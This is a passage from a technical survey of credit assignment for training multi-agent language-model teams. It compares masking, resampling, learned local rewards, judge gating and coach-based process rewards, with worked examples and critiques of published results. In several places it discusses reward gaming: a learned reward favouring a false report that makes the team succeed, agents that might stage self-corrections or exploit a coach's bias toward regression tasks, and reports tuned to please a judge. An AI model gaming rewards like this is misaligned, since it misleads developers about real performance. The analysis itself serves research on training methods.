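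Removing one agent at a time from the full team gives different credits. In the same example, each agent gets 1 because the team fails if either is missing, so the credits add up to twice the team's score. When two agents can each do the whole job alone, each gets 0, although the team scores 1. Credits used as a training signal don't have to add up to the team's score. They only have to point the average update in the right direction, and the credit from removing a single agent can do that.

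The full Shapley value requires the value of every possible group, and eight workers can form 256 groups. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a training method for a planner and its workers, all running on one model. SHARP starts from the Shapley formula but in practice uses the simpler calculation, in which the training procedure masks one worker's contribution and checks whether the final answer is still right. Each worker's reward is

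reward = 0.9 × (final answer correct) + 0.9 × (credit from masking) + 0.1 × (share of valid tool calls)

The planner gets the average of its workers' positive credits in place of a masking credit of its own.

One example question asks what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. A worker searched the web and found the right answer, 92%. With the worker's result masked, the planner guessed 85% from memory, so the worker earned full credit. Another question asks which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that no formal parties existed then, and the system answered accordingly. Without the worker, the system answered "Democratic-Republican". SHARP classed the worker as harmful because it measures contribution against the answer key, which was wrong.

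SHARP averaged 32.56% on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81% for MATPO, an earlier method that gives all instances the shared reward. The largest gain was from 47.00% to 50.76% on a 200-question test, or seven or eight more correct answers. After SHARP's training, masking a worker turned a right answer wrong for about 13% of worker calls and a wrong answer right for about 4%. The other 83% or so of calls received zero credit.

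SHARP's masked runs may also break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the output it is supposed to ignore. They mask one worker's report but keep the other workers' activity unchanged. If the planner wrote later briefs in response to that report, the results of the workers who received them would still reflect it.

### Removing an instance or resampling its output

"Without this instance" can mean two things. The developer can delete the instance and run the rest of the team, which measures the value of having the instance at all. The developer can also keep the instance and resample its output by having it write a new one, which measures whether the original output was better than the instance's usual work.

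In the router example, suppose that agent 2 is right and that agent 1 is right 60% of the time on this question. If agent 1 is deleted, the team scores 1. If its answer is resampled, the team scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 on average. A right answer from agent 1 therefore earns 0 under deletion and +0.32 under resampling, while a wrong answer earns −0.8 and −0.48, respectively. The gap between right and wrong is 0.8 under both methods, so they give agent 1 the same incentive to answer correctly.

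Resampling also corrects the odd rewards in the drug example. The drug A subagent wrongly reported 16% in rollout 4, but it found the right figure in three of the four rollouts. A fresh report would give the team a 75% chance of success, so the wrong report gets a reward of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 instead of the 0 it got under deletion. A fresh report on drug C could not have made the answer correct, so the correct report on that drug gets 0 instead of −1.

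Deleting an instance doesn't always leave an outcome to score. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a pair in which a Thinker reasons about a mathematics problem and a Solver writes the answer. The Solver can answer alone if the Thinker is deleted, but deleting the Solver leaves no answer, so the Solver instead gets a signal that combines the team's result with its solo result.

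Their results are mixed. In their main comparison, which covered four base models, training on this credit raised scores by 1.0 to 2.2 points over the shared reward on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On AMC23, a much smaller test, one model scored lower with contribution credit than with the shared reward (45.0% against 57.5%), while another scored higher (52.5% against 42.5%). With a different training algorithm, one model scored lower with contribution credit even on MATH500 (84.4% against 87.0%). Li and colleagues suggest that the shared reward holds up best where the Solver can already solve the problem alone.

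In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue for resampling a message instead of deleting it. Deletion makes later instances work around a gap that they would never meet in a real run. This shifts the credit of every possible message at that point by the same amount, and running more rollouts doesn't reduce the shift. The messages' ranking by credit stays the same, and by the baseline argument the average update is also unchanged, but the shift can mislead a developer who compares credits between instances.

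Their method, C3, returns to the point where an instance wrote its message and has it write several alternatives. The rest of the team continues from each one to the end. An alternative's credit is its average final score minus the average for the others. For a two-agent team with four continuations per alternative, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 continuations. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the practical maximum. A learned model that predicted the scores from the same data reached 0.29. When Chen and colleagues used C3 to train a two-agent team, it scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than a team trained with MAGRPO, the joint-reward method from Liu, Liang and colleagues. This is the clearest gain for contribution credit over a shared reward among agents that read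 each other's work, though the team had only two members.

### Training with three and nine agents

Ben-Gal and Tong tested their theory on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each agent was a copy of a small Llama model with its own trainable add-on weights and its own instructions. All the agents answered each problem, a router picked one answer, and training used only that answer's score.

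Noise was measured as the average squared size of an agent's update, relative to the shared reward. The exact contribution, computed by grading every answer, had 0.37 times the noise of the shared reward. Training can't use it because only the picked answer gets a grade. An estimate has to fill in the missing grades and correct for the router's choices by dividing by the probability of each pick. Once the router had learned to favour one agent, some of these probabilities became very small and the correction became very large. The estimate was 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward early in training and 15.4 times as noisy by the end. A modified signal that avoids the worst effects of this division reduced the noise to 0.73 times that of the shared reward.

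With three agents, the lower noise made no visible difference. Over seven training runs per signal, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.3 with the modified signal and 3.4 with the original estimate. These differences were well within what chance could produce. All four training predictions that Ben-Gal and Tong recorded in advance failed.

They expected a larger effect in larger teams, where the shared reward is noisier. They next tested teams of nine and had the router pick at random, so that no probability they divided by was smaller than one in nine. Each team contained three identical copies of an agent for each of two roles, plus three untrained agents. The copies saw the same problems and the same team results, but one learned from the shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the contribution signal. For one of the trained roles, the noise of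 the contribution estimate relative to the shared reward was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine.

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and how many copies collapsed, meaning they ended more than five points below the untrained agent.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
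| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |

At the three lowest rates, which made up the planned test, the contribution copy beat the shared-reward copy in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁵). Its best learning rate was also twice as high. Theory predicts this, because an update of step size η is sure to raise the expected score, on average, only if

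η < 2 × (size of the true gradient)² / (L × average squared size of the update)

where L measures how sharply the gradient changes. Less noise means smaller updates on average, which leaves room for larger steps. With each signal at its own best rate, the contribution copies gained 5.5 points more than the shared-reward copies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.1 to 20 points.

The contribution signal did not clearly beat winner-take-all (21 of 30 comparisons, p = 0.071). The random router makes this comparison unusually favorable to winner-take-all, because agents can't influence a random choice and so winner-take-all's bias disappears. It also makes the experiment unrealistic, since a real system would not choose among nine agents' answers at random. The agents also never read one another's work, so the experiment tests the noise that teammates add to a reward but not the interactions between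 them.

A further limit, which affects most current training, comes from dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as group relative policy optimization does. When Ben-Gal and Tong did this, the modified signal's noise rose from 0.73 to 1.92 times that of the shared reward. The division scales every signal to a similar size, which removes the benefit of a smaller one. Developers using contribution signals may have to leave that step out, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5.

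### The cost of counterfactual runs

Masking every worker roughly doubled SHARP's training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained system then used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100, so a heavily used product might offset some of the extra training compute. But the experiment did not compare masking with spending the same extra time on more rollouts with the shared reward. Developers need that comparison most, because the two signals have the same average update and more rollouts also reduce noise. Li and colleagues likewise say that their comparisons don't control for compute.

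Resampling can cost much more. In C3, the error in one credit has a variance of

σ² × n² / (B × (n − 1))

where n is the number of alternative messages, B is the total number of reruns at that point and σ² is the variance of the final score once the message is fixed. With four alternatives and four reruns of each, this comes to σ²/3. If the outcome after a given message is close to a coin flip, the typical error is still about 0.29 on a score that runs from 0 to 1, after 16 reruns for a single message. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, but a fixed budget has to cover every message. Eight reruns spread over five messages leave fewer than two alternatives each, so there is nothing to compare. Zhang lists this growth in cost with the length of the run and the number of messages as C3's main limitation.

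Developers can reduce the computation needed in several ways. C3 reruns only what comes after the message in question, so testing late messages takes less computation. When a router picks among finished answers, the training procedure can estimate contributions from the answers it already has, as Ben-Gal and Tong did. They also derive a rule for allocating exact checks, which favours cases where the estimate is likely to be wrong, where the result would change the update most and where the check takes little computation. On their recorded data, with enough computation to check a quarter of the cases, a practical version of the rule reduced the error to 24% of the error left by spreading checks evenly. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) describes a method that uses the same random draws in the real run and the alternative one, so that less of the difference between them is due to chance.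 It needs tools that return the same result every time, or stored copies of their results.

Long-running agents often lack such tools. Chen and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the record of the run contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the developer can resample the missing part from the right distribution. It fails if a website has changed since the original run. A team like Avalon-M1's works in shared files for up to five hours, so the developer would need a saved copy of those files for every message to be tested. Each rerun from an early message could take nearly as long as the original run.

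## Learning or correcting local rewards from system outcomes

Measuring contributions by rerunning the team requires fresh reruns throughout training. To need fewer, a developer can rerun the team from a limited number of alternative outputs, record which ones led to better final scores, and train a model to predict which outputs will do so. That model can then score new outputs without running the rest of the team. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) builds local rewards this way. Wu, Liu and colleagues, whose web-research team and report judge appeared earlier, instead keep the team's score as the only reward. Their method, LEAD-RL, uses the judge's labels to correct how that score is assigned to subagents.

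### A reward function for each component

Optimas works on systems whose components pass their outputs forward without loops. A component can be a language model with a prompt, a small model with trainable weights, or a search tool with a setting such as how many passages to return. Each component k that the developer wants to improve has a local reward function r_k(x_k, y_k), where x_k is the component's input and y_k is its output. All the reward functions share one language model, which processes the input and output together, but each has its own final layer that converts the model's representation into a number.

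The number is useful only if it has ranking alignment. For every system input x and any two outputs y and y′ that component k might produce,

r_k(x_k, y) ≥ r_k(x_k, y′) implies E[R | x, y] ≥ E[R | x, y′]

R is the system's final score, and E averages over the random behaviour of the downstream components, which receive component k's work directly or indirectly. Ranking alignment requires the local reward to match the system's preference only on average, while a factored reward must match it for every fixed set of the other agents' actions.

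To produce training data, Optimas runs the system as far as component k and samples two outputs from it. It then runs the downstream components from each output and labels the one with the higher average final score y⁺ and the other y⁻. This is the same kind of continuation that Chen and colleagues use in C3, except that here the result trains a model and doesn't serve directly as an advantage. The training loss is

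L_k = −E[log σ(r_k(x_k, y⁺) − r_k(x_k, y⁻))], where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

If the function gives both outputs the same reward, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the better output's reward is 2 higher than the other's and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 lower.

The labels can be noisy. By one system's accounting, a pair of outputs takes two full system runs, about one per output. Suppose one output leads to success 60% of the time and the other 40%. If each were run once, the results would differ in 52% of cases, and the better output would be the one that succeeded in only 69% of those. Many pairs can average out such errors, but a developer with a small budget has to choose between more pairs and more reliable ones.

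### Re-fitting and the validation gate

A local reward goes out of date when another component changes. If the orchestrator in the drug example learns to check surprising figures against a second source, a wrong report does less damage than it did when the reward function learned its ranking. Changing a component also gives later components unfamiliar inputs, on which their reward functions may be unreliable.

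Optimas therefore alternates between improving components and re-fitting their rewards:

1. It picks a component at random and makes a small change that raises its local reward. For a prompt, it ranks a few candidates by average local reward. For a model with trainable weights, it uses reinforcement learning.
2. It runs the whole system with the change on 20 validation inputs and keeps the change only if the total score rises.
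3. After an accepted change, it collects a small batch of new pairs and continues training the reward functions on them, together with stored older pairs.

Because of the validation step, Optimas never relies entirely on its local rewards. But the step uses only twenty inputs, so a harmful change can pass by chance. A change that lowered the true success rate from 70% to 65% would still pass about 30% of the time if the results of the two versions were independent. The real risk is probably smaller because both versions run on the same inputs, so the difficulty of those inputs affects both.

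Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, found that selecting prompts on so little data often fails. They ran six methods for improving prompts with 20 training questions per task, and on one model 49% of 72 runs scored below the plain starting prompt. They attribute this to noisy scores and overfitting to the few questions. The gate in Optimas should stop disastrous changes but can't reliably stop slightly harmful ones.

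### Results on five systems

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems. The table also gives the ranking accuracy of its reward functions, meaning how often they ranked the output with the higher expected system score first. The scores use different measures, so they can be compared only within a row.

| System | Before optimisation | Best other optimisation method | Optimas | Ranking accuracy, Optimas | Ranking accuracy, prompted judge |
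|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (product recommendation) | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 84.9% | 51.3% |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 65.3% | 49.5% |
| STaRK-Prime (biomedical retrieval) | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 76.6% | 54.4% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 72.4% | 50.0% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 90.6% | 42.5% |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but for product recommendation and programming it calculates the gain from a baseline that was not the highest in its own results. Using the highest baseline throughout lowers the average to about 10.6%. Much of that gain comes from retrieval and multi-step questions. The programming gain amounts to one or two tasks out of 70.

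The closest comparison between a local reward and a shared one is in the product recommendation system. A baseline trained the system's two small models directly on the final score and reached 21.9% accuracy, against 24.2% for Optimas. The difference is about two of the 99 test cases, and Optimas also tuned the prompt of a third component. The baseline needed more than three times as many system runs as Optimas, so the evidence that learned rewards reduce the number of runs is stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy.

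The reward functions ranked pairs correctly 77.96% of the time on average. GPT-4o, prompted with 20 examples to score the same outputs, was correct 49.52% of the time, no better than guessing. High ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gain, because a component may have little room to improve. The programming system had the best-aligned rewards but one of the smaller improvements.

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues also tested alignment more directly. They optimised one component in the product recommendation system and one in the HotpotQA system, using reward functions of varying ranking accuracy, then measured each system's score. Better-aligned rewards led to higher system scores. This is good evidence that alignment matters, because only the reward function varied, but the test covered just two components.

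A separate check on the HotpotQA system varied the number of passages that the search tool returned and compared the average local reward with the final score. The local reward was highest at 5 passages and the final score at 10, but choosing 5 would have lowered the final score by only about half a point. The two disagreed more at other settings. Going from 2 passages to 3 raised the local reward but lowered the final score to its lowest value in the test.

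### Improving one component at a time

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Optimas converges to a component-wise maximum. At such a point, no change to a single component can raise the system's expected score, though changing two components together still might.

Suppose the subagents in the drug example can report dropout as either a percentage or a count of patients, and the orchestrator's prompt can expect either form. The team succeeds 70% of the time when both use percentages, 80% when both use counts, and 40% when the formats don't match. Counts do better because they show differences in trial size. A team that starts with percentages will keep using them, because changing only the subagents' format or only the orchestrator's prompt lowers the success rate to 40%. A well-aligned local reward therefore scores either change as worse, and the validation gate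 rejects it.

Even without local rewards, a team trained by gradient updates on the shared reward can get stuck at the same point, because an instance that occasionally tries counts will usually meet a teammate that still uses percentages. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues make a similar defence, calling this a standard limit of optimisation on problems with several local optima.

In simple pipelines, choosing each agent's prompt separately may lose little. Zhang, Wang and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of two agents and tested all 100 combinations on three tasks with two models. The best combination scored 0 to 3.3 points higher than the pair of individually best prompts, and they found no significant interaction between the agents' prompts. They expect stronger interactions where agents share files or other changing data, exchange structured data, work in loops or form longer chains. An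 orchestrator that revises its plan after reading reports has at least one of those features, so their result may not apply to it.

### Correct rankings with the wrong stakes

Ranking alignment compares different outputs for the same input. It doesn't limit how large the reward differences on one input can be relative to those on another, but an optimiser that maximises average reward adds these differences together. The following example is an analysis of the condition, not a published finding.

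Half of the questions are close calls, where two drugs have nearly the same dropout rate. The other half are easy, with dropout rates far apart. On close calls, the team succeeds 90% of the time with an exact figure and 50% with a rounded one. On easy questions, the success rates are 96% and 94%. An exact figure earns 1 point more local reward than a rounded one on close calls and 5 points more on easy questions, so the local reward always ranks the two outputs correctly.

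The subagent has time to search only one source, and its prompt has to name the same source for every question. Trial registries have the exact figures for the close calls, and journals have them for the easy questions.

| Prompt | Local reward, close calls | Local reward, easy questions | Average local reward | Team's average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search registries | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 92% |
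| Search journals | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 73% |

An optimiser that starts with the registry prompt and follows the local reward will switch to journals. This raises the average local reward fivefold but lowers the team's success rate by 19 points. If the subagent could search both sources, it would find exact figures for every question and the exaggerated stakes would do no harm. They do harm here because the subagent has to do worse on some inputs to do better on others, which is normal for a small model or a single prompt.

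This case contradicts a step in the theory behind Optimas. One lemma states that if a change to one component raises the average local reward, it can't lower the average system score. The proof relies on the inference that if the average rises, the local reward is at least as high as before on almost every input. In this example, the average rises even though the reward falls on half of the inputs.

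Noise in the labels can partly restore information about how much the options in a pair differ in expected system score. Large differences produce near-unanimous labels and small ones produce divided labels, so training can recover the size of a difference from how often the labels agree. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward is proportional to the expected system score if the labels follow one particular noise curve. If the labels are always correct, every pair is unanimous and the data no longer distinguish large differences from small ones. Averaging more reruns per label therefore makes the ranking more reliable but removes information about the size of the differences.

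The noise from ordinary runs may not follow the right curve either. If scores are pass-or-fail, each output is run once, and the developer discards ties, minimizing the loss fits the local reward to the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Raising p from 40% to 60% then adds 0.81 to the reward, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 2.40, so a gain of 9 percentage points would count about three times as much as a gain of 20.

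A developer could train the function to predict the average final score, so that its rewards would reflect how much the final score changes. That may be harder to predict, and C3's comparison model, which learned to predict scores, ranked messages poorly. The validation gate is a simpler defence. On 20 inputs, the journal prompt would produce on average about four fewer successes than the registry prompt, and the gate would usually catch that difference.

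### What a reward learned from outcomes passes on

A local reward trained this way rewards whatever raises the team's score, including behaviour that a developer might not want. One example is the false report of 17% for drug C, which let the team succeed when the figure for drug A was wrong. If the drug A subagent makes that error a quarter of the time and the report on drug B is always right, the team succeeds 75% of the time with the true figure for drug C and every time with the false one. An aligned reward must therefore rank the false report above the true one.

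The reward function could learn to prefer inflated figures for drug C only if it had some clue that drug C is not the answer. But the alignment condition doesn't rule this out, and a better-aligned function would be more likely to learn this preference. Although the function scores a single report, the labels make the subagent's incentives depend on the team's outcome again.

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues found a milder effect in a real system. Their reward function for HotpotQA came to favour short outputs, and the prompt it selected limited the length of the component's output. They attribute this to the system's score, which measures the answer's word overlap with the reference answer and so falls when the answer contains extra words. The preference for short outputs was easy to spot and probably harmless.

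### Judges that compare scored runs

A prompted model may still be able to assign credit, even though GPT-4o failed the ranking test, where it had to predict which output would serve the system better. *CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) instead gives a model every agent's outputs from several runs on the same question, along with each run's final score. The model assigns each agent in each run a credit between −1 and +1, and a separate optimiser uses these credits to improve the agents' prompts.

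This system scored 84.0% on grade-school mathematics. When Zehle gave every agent the global score as its credit, accuracy fell by 13.4 points with the same number of optimisation steps. The credit model uses tokens, so Zehle also let the global-score version use that many extra tokens for more steps, which reduced the gap to 4.4 points. These figures come from one random seed, but most work on contribution credit lacks this kind of equal-budget comparison.

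In CANTANTE, comparing runs in pairs instead of groups of three lowered accuracy by 54.4 points. Optimas can use pairs because the two runs share everything up to the component being evaluated. CANTANTE varies all the agents' prompts at once, so two runs give the model little basis for deciding which change affected the outcome.

*Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) tests what happens without such comparisons. Its teams of agents improve by rewriting their written skills while their models stay fixed, and the researchers planted harmful skills among them. An earlier method that assesses each run separately rewarded a harmful skill merely for being present in successful runs, and the team ended below its starting score. A method that compared several runs of the same question, agent by agent, gave every planted skill credit with the correct sign and restored the team's score to that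 of a clean skill library.

### LEAD-RL's gate on the team advantage

The subagents of Wu, Liu and colleagues face the same problem when they inherit the team advantage. In LEAD-RL, the judge's label on each report determines what happens to the advantage A:

| Label | Advantage for the subagent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | max(A, 0) | Blocks blame for a team failure |
| Neutral | A | Leaves the advantage unchanged |
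| Harmful | min(A, 0) | Blocks credit for a team success |

The orchestrator always receives the full team advantage. In the four rollouts of the drug question, suppose the judge labels every correct report helpful and every wrong report harmful:

| Rollout | Error | Team advantage | Report on A | Report on B | Report on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | B reported as 9% | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
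| 3 | C reported as 2% | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | A reported as 16% | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The shared reward pushed the drug B subagent towards its wrong figure, and the contribution signal gave it nothing to learn from. The gate favours the right figure, which gets +1 in rollout 1, while the wrong figure gets 0. It can do this because the label adds information about the report's quality that isn't in the final score. But the gate never penalizes the wrong figure in a successful rollout, and if all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, the team advantage is zero and the labels have no effect.

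The result depends on the judge detecting the error in rollout 2. The judge has the reference answer, drug A, but no reference figure for drug B. The incorrect dropout rate of 9% still correctly rules out drug B, so the judge would have to identify from the search excerpts that the figure came from the wrong trial. If it labels the report neutral, the wrong figure keeps its +1.

LEAD-RL then multiplies each advantage by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training, and divides by the number of subagents in the rollout whose gated advantage isn't zero. The division stops large teams from dominating the update, but it also means that a subagent penalized alone takes the full weighted penalty. At a weight of 0.4, each correct report in rollout 1 gets about +0.13, while the single wrong report in rollout 3 gets −0.4.

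### Whether the gate is gradient-correct

The gate does not always give the correct gradient, because a safe baseline must not depend on the instance's own output, and a label on the instance's own report does.

The bias is easy to calculate when half of the rollouts succeed, so that the team advantage is +1 or −1. Leave aside the later weighting, and let p be the team's chance of success after a given report:

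| Label | Average advantage without the gate | Average advantage with the gate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2p − 1 | p | +(1 − p) |
| Neutral | 2p − 1 | 2p − 1 | 0 |
| Harmful | 2p − 1 | −(1 − p) | −p |

The labels never change the team's score, but on average the gate has the same effect on a subagent as a bonus for the helpful label and a penalty for the harmful one. The bonus is largest when the team usually fails despite the report. Wu, Liu and colleagues describe the labels as filtering misassigned credit, not as an additional process reward, which is true only of the team's score.

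The gate can reverse which behaviour training favours. Suppose a subagent writes two kinds of report equally often. Thorough reports are labelled helpful, but they make the key figure hard to find, and the team succeeds 40% of the time. Terse reports are labelled neutral because they cite no source, but the team succeeds 60% of the time. Without the gate, thorough reports average a reward of −0.2 and terse ones +0.2, so training favours terse reports. The gate raises the average for thorough reports to +0.4 and leaves the average for terse ones at +0.2, so training favours thorough reports instead.

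Among reports with the same label, the gate preserves the team's preferences, because a higher p gives a higher average advantage under every label. The bias arises only when the subagent can move between labels. The bias does little harm if helpful reports do make success more likely, and the gate may then speed up learning by removing misleading updates. A developer who uses the gate assumes that the judge's view of a useful report is more reliable than a few noisy final scores. Wu, Liu and colleagues state that they judge a report's usefulness as evidence and do not estimate its causal effect on the answer.

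### Results with and without the gate

Wu, Liu and colleagues compared four versions of their model on BrowseComp. The three reinforcement learning versions all started from the same model, which had already trained on worked examples. Critical-path cost counts the tool calls that must happen in sequence, so when several subagents work in parallel, it includes only the calls in the longest branch.

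| Version | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical-path cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 72.50% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Only the orchestrator trained | 70.39% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Both roles, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Both roles, LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

LEAD-RL scored 2.49 points higher than shared credit, with a critical-path cost 24.5% lower. But both of the other reinforcement learning versions fell below their starting point, so much of LEAD-RL's accuracy advantage comes from avoiding that decline. It gained only 0.99 points over the starting model. The accuracy gains could easily be partly luck. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the results are independent, and somewhat less here because both versions answered the same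 questions.

The evidence for shorter searches looks stronger. The training runs had different lengths, with 60 recorded updates for LEAD-RL and 34 for shared credit, but the gap was already wide at update 30, when LEAD-RL's critical path was 132 steps long and the shared-credit version's was 226. Both versions were then answering about 55% of their training questions correctly. The reward did not penalize long searches. Wu, Liu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports leave the orchestrator with fewer mistakes to investigate, though they did not measure this directly. After about 50 updates, however, LEAD-RL's searches began to lengthen without a lasting rise in accuracy.

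The rise in helpful reports is weaker evidence, because the same rubric that steered training also measured the improvement. Some of the rise may come from reports that score higher with the judge without helping the orchestrator more. None of the four versions adds the judge's label directly to the subagent's reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether the gate works better than a simple bonus for helpful reports.

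## Scoring each worker on its own subtask

LEAD-RL's judge can keep a subagent from being credited or blamed for the team's result, but it never gives the subagent a separate reward. A developer can go further and score each subagent only on its assigned subtask, using a fixed check or a judge.

Suppose the developer had the true dropout rates for the drug question and gave each subagent a reward of 1 for the right figure and 0 for a wrong one. Each subagent was right in three of its four rollouts. The training procedure compares those four reports and gives each correct one (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The drug B subagent now learns to avoid its wrong figure.

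Scoring each subtask separately also avoids penalizing a subagent for another's mistake. In rollout 3, the good report on drug A got −1 under the single run-wide advantage, which *Dr. MAS* (2026) also describes. Scored on its own, that report gets +0.58. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) raises the same problem for feedback from a language model. If the model ranks the agents' actions jointly, one agent's bad action can cancel the credit for another's good one. The method therefore has the model rank outcomes separately from each agent's perspective.

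Separate scores help most on hard questions. If all four rollouts fail, the team advantages are all zero, but the twelve reports in those rollouts still differ in quality, so scoring them separately provides a training signal. Scoring every action within a subtask provides even more signal.

All of this depends on accurate scores. A subtask without a stored answer usually needs a judge to score it, and the prompted judge in the Optimas experiments did no better than chance.

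### A coach for every action

Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, trained teams almost entirely on a judge's scores. Their method, MAPPA, uses a strong language model as a "coach" that scores each action from 0 to 10. The coach reads the agent's role, input and action, and its tools' output, including error messages that the agent may not have seen. It also gets the correct answer or the measured quality of the predictions, but only when it scores the last agent's last action.

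Each team has three agents that work in a fixed order without an orchestrator, so the developers know every subtask in advance and can write the coach's criteria to match. Each agent has its own weights, so training one does not change the others.

The coach can catch errors that don't cause a crash. In one run, an agent preparing medical data for stroke prediction listed the columns to process before it created two new ones, so the later steps would silently drop both. The coach found the bug and scored the work 0.6 on the rescaled range from 0 to 1. In another run, it gave 0.8 to a geometry solution that never reached an answer, praising the agent for testing an assumption and abandoning it. A reward for the final answer would not have credited this. Training on such scores might also teach an agent to stage self-corrections to earn a higher score.

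A mathematics training run needed roughly 3,000 to 10,000 coach calls, at an estimated cost of $50 to $150. MAPPA does not need to rerun the team, unlike the counterfactual methods.

### How local the coach's scores are

MAPPA does not train an action on its own score alone. It also adds the scores of later actions:

A_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

Here r is the coach's score minus a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The paper's main description doesn't specify whose later actions count, but according to the appendix the sum runs "within each agent's trajectory". If it ran over the whole team, an early agent would be rewarded partly for its colleagues' scores. For example, if the first agent's two actions score 0.6 and 0.8, and its colleagues then score 0.5 and 0.1, its first action gets 1.4 rather than the team-wide total of 2.0. The training procedure then normalises these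 totals across all agents and tasks in the batch.

As written, the formula favours spreading work over more turns because it adds up positive scores. A single excellent action that finishes the job gets 0.9, while the first of five mediocre actions scored at 0.5 each gets 2.5, the sum of all five. Li, Ren and Yan do not report whether their agents learned to spread out their work.

The team's outcome enters the reward through the coach's instructions. In mathematics, the coach rates how much an agent's output helps the overall system succeed. In data science, if the team produces no predictions, the coach has to identify which agent was at fault. For example, a missing test-data file counts against the first agent, and a missing model file counts against the second.

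Under the scoring guide that Li, Ren and Yan published, this tracing doesn't fully protect an agent that merely ran into another agent's mistake, although they say it does. The guide gives 2 or 3 to code that crashed because of upstream failures, but 4 or 5 to an attempt whose code had errors. An agent can therefore still lose reward over a file that another agent failed to save, and lose more than if it had written a bug itself.

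### Results in data science and mathematics

The data-science team handles prediction tasks in the style of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. A Data Engineer prepares the data, a Modeler trains a predictive model and an Analyst uses that model to produce the predictions. All three start as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Li, Ren and Yan trained them on 64 tasks and tested them on six others, four that ask for a category (classification) and two that ask for a number (regression). The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

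| Point in training | Classification successes | Regression successes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 12 of 24 (50.0%) |
| After 11 passes through the tasks | 9 of 16 (56.2%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| After 21 passes | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |

The reported gain of 16.7 points is four extra successes on six tasks. It comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run that was tested every two steps, so the same six tasks were used both to choose the checkpoint and to measure it.

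Nearly all of the paper's other headline figure, a quality improvement of up to 47%, comes from two more attempts succeeding. The figure measures the drop in average error on regression tasks, with each failed attempt counted as an error of 50%. Among successful attempts, the error fell only from 7.1% to 6.9%.

On math problems, one agent drafts a solution, another can check it by running code, and a third gives the final answer. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 66.7% on 30 problems from AIME 2025, an American competition, and from 78.1% to 85.9% on 32 problems from the easier AMC. With a smaller model, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 29.2% on AIME and from 60.9% to 78.1% on AMC.

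These results also come from single runs, and Li, Ren and Yan report the best-scoring checkpoint for each test. They ran each problem four times, so the smaller model's AIME gain is six more correct attempts out of 120. Picking the best of about two dozen noisy scores could produce that gain without any learning. This explanation is much less plausible for the larger model's gain of 21 attempts.

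Every baseline in MAPPA is the untrained team. No run trains the same three agents on the final result alone, which would be the most important comparison. MAPPA is therefore good evidence that a coach's scores can train a team, but it is not evidence that they do so better than a shared reward.

### The drift towards regression tasks

In the second half of the data-science run, classification success fell back to its starting level. Regression success stayed at its peak, and the typical error on successful regression attempts kept falling, from 9.5% to 8.0%. Li, Ren and Yan reviewed the coach's scores and found that it had scored all three agents higher on regression tasks throughout. For the Data Engineer, the gap grew from 1.15 points at the start to 1.67 at the end. They suspect that the agents learned to exploit this bias.

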